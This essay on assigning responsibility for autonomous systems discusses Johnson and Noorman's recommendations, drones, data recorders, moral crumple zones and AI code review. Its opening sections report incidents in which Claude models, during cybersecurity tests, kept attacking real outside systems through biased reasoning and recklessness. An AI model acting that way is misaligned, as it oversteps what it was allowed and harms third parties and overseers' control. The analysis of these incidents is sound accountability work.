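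Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), traced the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environments the models were using. Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the models' own conduct would be at fault.

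A sociotechnical description suits this account because many people contributed. Irregular's engineers gave one fictional company a name that matched a real web domain. Anthropic's instructions did not limit where the models could look for their target, and Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards it adds to released versions. Both companies could have reviewed the test records more thoroughly.

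In September, Anthropic revised its judgment in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also disclosed a fourth incident. It still considered the configuration error the proximate cause, but it now found two faults in the models' conduct: "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and "recklessness", a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims in July about what Claude believed.

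To investigate this, researchers restarted the models from points in the original records and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change Claude Mythos 5's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 became significantly less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures are little guide to ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. But both models faced the same kind of test, so the large difference between them is good evidence that the model mattered as well as the setup.

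Johnson and Noorman's definition can accommodate this, since a sociotechnical system includes artifacts as well as people. Their reasons for recommending it are more one-sided. They want to draw attention to people whom others overlook, but they don't discuss the opposite mistake of finding a human error and then no longer examining the machine. Anthropic nearly made that mistake in July. If it had stopped at the human error, it could have closed the internet connection and left the models unchanged.

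Studying the models' conduct also revealed more human decisions. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises meant to teach appropriate boundaries, for example by rewarding the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic chose the version without the exercises, largely because employees found it much more usable. It now thinks that removing them was a mistake and likely contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior, although it found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. A full description of the system should include the people who made that choice, whom an investigation of the misconfiguration alone would have missed.

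Recommendation 3 raises the question of what kind of autonomy these models had. They worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run without human intervention, and they chose their own methods and sometimes the wrong targets. They did not choose the goal, and Anthropic found no evidence that any of them pursued one beyond the assigned exercise. They had a great deal of machine autonomy, but this does not establish that they had moral autonomy. People who call a person "reckless" usually mean to blame them, but Anthropic uses the word for a pattern of behavior, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about questions such as what it means for a model to hold a belief. Concluding from the word alone that Mythos 5 was to blame would repeat the mistake of inferring moral autonomy from machine autonomy.

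The incidents also show how hard it can be to establish what each actor contributed. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, and that the three companies pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributed the matching company name to "human oversight" and said that the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model's behaviour, but Anthropic later described its own model's conduct in that incident as reckless.

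Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that Irregular's account implied three different causes for the matching name: a failure of process, an unavoidable limitation, and a domain that came to overlap with the test only later. He also objected that Irregular had not named anyone as responsible for the corrective measures.

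Anthropic said in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This helps get repairs done when several parties are involved, because nobody has to wait for the others to accept blame. But it does not establish what each party contributed, and outsiders have little reason to rely on the parties' own accounts. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents with access to Anthropic's records and employees.

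## How responsibility should be arranged: early design and responsibility practices

Investigators can work out what each person and machine contributed to an accident only if someone arranged beforehand to keep records and decided who would do which job. Recommendation 2 covers when to make these arrangements, and Recommendation 4 covers what they consist of. Johnson and Noorman connect the two by arguing that if developers consider responsibility practices early, people can put policies for assigning responsibility in place and improve them as the technology nears completion.

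### Design choices that limit later ones

*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* uses Google's autonomous car as an example of addressing responsibility too late. Google's tests on public roads quickly started a debate about whether existing laws and liability rules in California and Nevada could cover such cars. By then Google had developed much of the car and decided a good deal about how it should behave. The few earlier discussions of responsibility had little influence on the design. Similarly, engineers had been developing drones for over fifty years before the debate about responsibility for them gained momentum, mainly because of their use in war.

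Addressing responsibility late is a problem because responsibility depends on who does what, and designers decide much of that. In their conference paper, Johnson and Noorman illustrate this by comparing an autonomous car with a conventional one, in which a person steers and works the pedals. The designers of an autonomous car give some tasks to the machine and leave others to people, such as maintaining the software and deciding where to go. If a manufacturer removes the steering wheel and pedals, lawmakers can no longer require passengers to take over in an emergency unless they also make the manufacturer redesign the car.

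Johnson and Noorman warn that people may take on a responsibility during one phase of development, such as testing, without anyone explicitly assigning it or considering the eventual users. For example, a test engineer might clean a car's sensors every morning without anyone recording this as a duty. The first owner would then not know that the car's safety depended on it.

Johnson and Noorman's main example of a better arrangement is the data recorder. Designers can build in a system that records how a vehicle operates, so that investigators can later reconstruct the events before an accident and decide who is accountable. The conference paper adds that such devices can monitor human behavior as well as the machine's. This is important because, if a car hits a barrier just after signaling its driver to take over, a log of speed and steering will show only that nobody turned the wheel. Engineers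 have to decide in advance to record the time of the signal too, so that investigators can tell whether the driver had a realistic chance to react.

Even with a complete log, people still have to agree on how much warning a driver is entitled to, so Recommendation 2 depends on Recommendation 4.

Johnson and Noorman also mention user interfaces, which can make it easier or harder to operate a drone responsibly. An operator who can see that the drone's estimate of its position has become unreliable can take over or bring it home. If the interface doesn't show this, she has the same duty but lacks the information to fulfil it.

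### Acting before the uses are known

Anticipatory ethics analyses a technology's ethical issues while its design can still change. Johnson and Noorman count value sensitive design and responsible innovation among such approaches. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain that, in value sensitive design, ethical aims should shape a technology during the design phase and eventually become requirements that engineers can build to. For example, the aim that a car should support accountability could become a requirement that it record the time of every request to the driver.

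Johnson and Noorman admit in the conference paper that ethical issues may be difficult to address at this early stage, because it is uncertain what the technology will look like and how people will use it. The later article omits this admission. Their only answer to this difficulty is that design decisions often rule out ethical arrangements that people might have wanted. That is a good reason not to wait, but it doesn't show that an early analysis will identify the right problems.

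The objection is much weaker against some measures than others. A data recorder is useful whether lawmakers eventually hold owners, manufacturers or software companies responsible, so engineers can install one without predicting the law. But whether owners should be responsible for every accident depends on how much they will be able to do to prevent accidents, which people may not know until the cars are in use. Recommendation 2 is therefore most convincing for measures that keep later options open. People can revisit the other measures if they improve policies as the technology develops, as Johnson and Noorman suggest.

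Johnson and Noorman also expect early attention to ethics to produce better technologies, partly because developers will avoid designs that the public would eventually reject. This is plausible, but they give no evidence from a finished project. The cases of Google's car and drones show that people often address ethics late. This doesn't establish that starting earlier would have led to a better result.

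### How people come to have responsibilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have well-defined, direct consequences. But someone working with complex technology may have only partial control over the outcome and may only partly understand where an action will lead. In Recommendation 4, Johnson and Noorman therefore suggest examining what people in a particular setting expect of one another, what they owe, and what is likely to happen if they fail.

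They illustrate this with a new engineer. Managers and colleagues tell her what the job entails. She finds some of her duties in training manuals, procedures, codes of ethics and regulations, and picks up others from the organisation's informal habits. Her colleagues assume that by accepting the job, she has accepted its duties. If she neglects them, someone may speak to her privately or raise the matter at her annual evaluation. After a prominent failure such as the *Challenger* disaster, in which a US space shuttle broke apart, the public may demand an explanation from the whole profession.

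A soldier's responsibility for following orders similarly comes from both military culture and formal codes, which military courts refine in their decisions. The conference paper describes soldiers who press a button to deploy a drone and are instructed on the circumstances in which they may press it. They also learn their responsibilities through broader training, knowing the consequences of failure and seeing others held to account. Their equipment and physical surroundings can make these responsibilities easier or harder to fulfil.

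In other settings, people disagree about who is responsible. If a search engine returns pornography for an innocent query, some people would blame the person who searched, while others would blame the search engine's designers or the owners of the websites. Listing everyone in the sociotechnical system doesn't resolve this, because the disagreement is about what each of them should have done.

Johnson and Noorman's idea of a practice includes both formal rules and informal customs. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* recommends separating them, with "responsibility practices" reserved for everyday praise and blame and "accountability frameworks" used for organised systems in which an institution rewards or punishes behavior under set rules. The distinction is useful because the two can place blame on different parties. A hospital might discipline a nurse for a robot's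 mistake under its written rules while all her colleagues blame the manufacturer. Johnson and Noorman's broader term makes it easier to see how rules and customs influence each other, but someone who wants to change a practice still needs to know whether the rules or the customs are at fault.

### Drones and renegotiated responsibility

New technology can unsettle practices that once worked well. Noorman's *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* examines this in the US armed forces after they introduced unmanned aircraft. She describes simultaneous negotiations about what the technology should do and mean and about how people should interpret and assign responsibility.

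According to the 2014 article, pilots had to learn new skills, commanders had to develop new strategies, and the armed forces introduced new procedures and changed how they made decisions. People then had to work out new ways of assigning responsibility inside and outside the military. Johnson and Noorman took the growing media debate about drone warfare as a sign that the United States was still developing its norms, policies and laws.

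This case supports their claim that the aircraft's technical features did not settle who was responsible. But describing how the armed forces negotiated an arrangement does not show that the arrangement is fair. Commanders have more power than the pilots they command, and people killed by mistake in a drone strike have no part in the negotiation.

### Whether a practice can be wrong

Johnson and Noorman write that who is responsible "depends on the responsibility practices in the context at issue". This could mean only that practices determine whom people will hold responsible. It could also mean that practices determine who really is responsible, which is a much stronger claim.

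*Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2024) traces this question to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Before Strawson, philosophers commonly assumed that people are responsible because they have certain capacities, such as control over what they do, and that this makes it appropriate to hold them responsible. On the usual reading of Strawson, people are instead responsible because others hold them responsible, through reactions such as resentment.

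If most people started holding young children morally responsible, the second view would seem to imply that the children really were responsible, which is absurd. Someone who puts capacities first can easily explain the mistake, since young children lack the necessary understanding. Defenders of the second view usually reply that a reaction must also be fitting, meaning that there is a reason of the right kind for feeling it. Oimann and Tollon give the example of someone who mistakes a piece of wood in the water for a snake. The fear is reasonable from that person's perspective, but it is unfitting because there is no snake. Resentment of a small child may be unfitting in the same way.

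Oimann and Tollon assign writers to the second view if they ground responsibility in practices that change over time. Recommendation 4 meets that test. But Oimann and Tollon list Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* among works arguing that AI cases meet the traditional conditions for responsibility, which fits the first view better. Johnson and Noorman never say which comes first.

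Oimann and Tollon report that a growing number of psychological studies find that people tend to attribute responsibility to robots. Johnson and Noorman need an answer to this, because if practices alone determine who is responsible, a community that consistently blamed robots would not be making a mistake. They could still object that human responsibility is a better norm, but then they would be judging the practice by something outside it.

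A more moderate position seems right. Practices create many specific duties. For example, a hospital worker has no duty to charge the delivery robot until someone gives them that job. But whether it is fair to blame the worker when the robot fails also depends on what they knew and could do, which the hospital cannot change by rewriting a job description. Oimann and Tollon suggest that Michael McKenna's theory, which treats being responsible and being held responsible as interdependent, could help reconcile the two sides.

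### Blame without control

Elish's "moral crumple zone" is an example of a responsibility practice that goes wrong, because the nearest operator takes the blame for a system they could barely control. Blaming the operator protects the people who designed and bought the system, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside.

An article on AIhub argues that Elish's idea misses part of the injustice. Operators also prevent most failures by continuously correcting the machine's small errors, and others then credit the machine with being reliable. If so, this misplaced credit is dangerous as well as unfair. A manager who believes the machine is reliable on its own may give the operator more machines to watch, until she can no longer make the corrections that kept it safe.

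Such a practice can have every feature of the engineer's example. The manual may describe the operator's duty to intervene, she may have accepted that duty when she took the job, and her employer may punish her for failing. None of this gives her enough time or information to intervene. Johnson and Noorman say that people must create the appropriate conditions for others to be responsible, and that a drone operator must be in a position to understand what the aircraft is doing, but they offer no test of whether those conditions exist.

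### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to explain "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the human may only have to press a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions that together come close to a test.

The first is tracking, which means that a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would call off an attack because children are present, the weapon must detect the children and hold back. A system can pass tests without doing this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on pictures like its training pictures, but it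 would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The second condition, tracing, is that it must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who designed or used it and has a proper technical and moral understanding of it. A drunk driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to an earlier decision, as with the driver who has epilepsy. If someone secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility traces back to that person instead.

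Their example of a pilot shows how this works when many people are involved. Modern aircraft have collision avoidance systems that can steer them away from each other, and the pilot can override the system. Before flying, a pilot should check that the equipment will allow the right action in an emergency, or have someone else check. A pilot who neglects this and then cannot avoid a collision may be responsible for it. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, that person may be responsible. Designers should not make the pilot's check impossible or unreasonably difficult.

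Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present these conditions as requirements for designing systems, but people can also use them to judge responsibility practices. A practice that automatically blames the pilot doesn't meet the conditions when the relevant failure happened earlier, in the workshop or the design office. There is also a practical reason to avoid such practices: Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that legal responsibility without the relevant kind of control may be difficult to enforce in court, however strong the political will to hold a human responsible.

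Somebody must still decide whose reasons a system should track under this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about this, and that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends. Tracing requires only that a suitable person exists. An engineer who fully understands a weapon may satisfy this condition without owing anyone an explanation, unless a separate practice requires her to give one.

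### When approval becomes a formality

The conditions for responsibility can also disappear gradually while the formal practice stays the same. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) consider companies in which AI agents write software, automated tests check it, and a human must approve each change before it goes into use. They define a "responsibility vacuum" as a situation in which a change goes ahead although nobody has both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it well enough to take responsibility for it.

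Their model compares two rates. *G* is the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, and *H* is the number that people can meaningfully check in that time. Reviewers can understand what they approve as long as *G* is no greater than *H*, but when *G* is far above *H*, they have too little time for each decision and approval becomes a formality.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose agents produce 60 changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to check.

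- Checking every change would take 20 hours.
- Two reviewers with four hours each have eight hours between them, which is enough for 24 changes.
- If they must approve all 60 that day, they approve 36 unread.

They could instead spend eight minutes on each change, but then they would not check any properly. The company's records would look the same either way, with a reviewer's name beside each approval.

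Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more automated tests makes this worse. Busy reviewers can check that the tests passed faster than they can read the code, so they read less code as test results accumulate. After a failure, the reviewer points to the tests, which may rest on an agent's own report that it finished the work, and nobody involved both authorised the change and understood it.

This conceptual model uses schematic examples and no data. Romanchuk and Bondar say it needs none, which is true of the arithmetic, but only evidence can show whether extra tests lead reviewers to read less code. Better tools might also cut a proper check to eight minutes, so the two reviewers could handle all 60 changes. Romanchuk and Bondar would reply that this only postpones the problem, because if the agents then produced 120 changes, 60 would again go unread.

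That reply assumes that the company lets the number grow. Somebody decided how many agents to run and how many reviewers to employ, and that person could have calculated that the reviewers would be unable to read every change. Johnson and Noorman could therefore accept that nobody can answer for a particular unread change, and still hold the manager responsible for running the process this way.

Romanchuk and Bondar give companies three options. A company can limit changes to the number people can check, which is 24 a day in the example. It can make someone responsible for a whole batch of changes or for the system. Or it can let the automated system approve changes and treat the results as the organisation's liability, which would require legal arrangements that barely exist.

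The second option is a new responsibility practice in Johnson and Noorman's sense. The owner of a batch would have to know how often changes fail and how much damage they can do, perhaps by having people examine a sample, but she would not have to understand all 60 changes. Her colleagues would need to know what she answers for, and the company would have to decide what happens if too many changes fail. She would also need the power to stop the agents or bring in more reviewers, because without it the company would only have moved the moral crumple zone from the reviewers to her.

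### Auditors for AI companies

Formal practices are now being negotiated for the companies that build the most advanced AI. In December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant partly to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, as Claude did in the incidents of 2026. There is no evidence that Johnson and Noorman's article influenced any of this.

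The accord that the companies signed with the White House in September contained four commitments but no dates, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The new dates make it clearer what others can expect of the companies, but it is less clear what happens if a company falls short. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no set date to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who reports much later. The companies also only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

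An outside auditor could reduce reliance on a company's own account of an incident if the auditor can see the company's records and publish its findings. By the standard of Recommendation 2, the commitments come late for models already in use. For models still in development, the companies and their auditors can decide now which records to keep and who must act on a warning.
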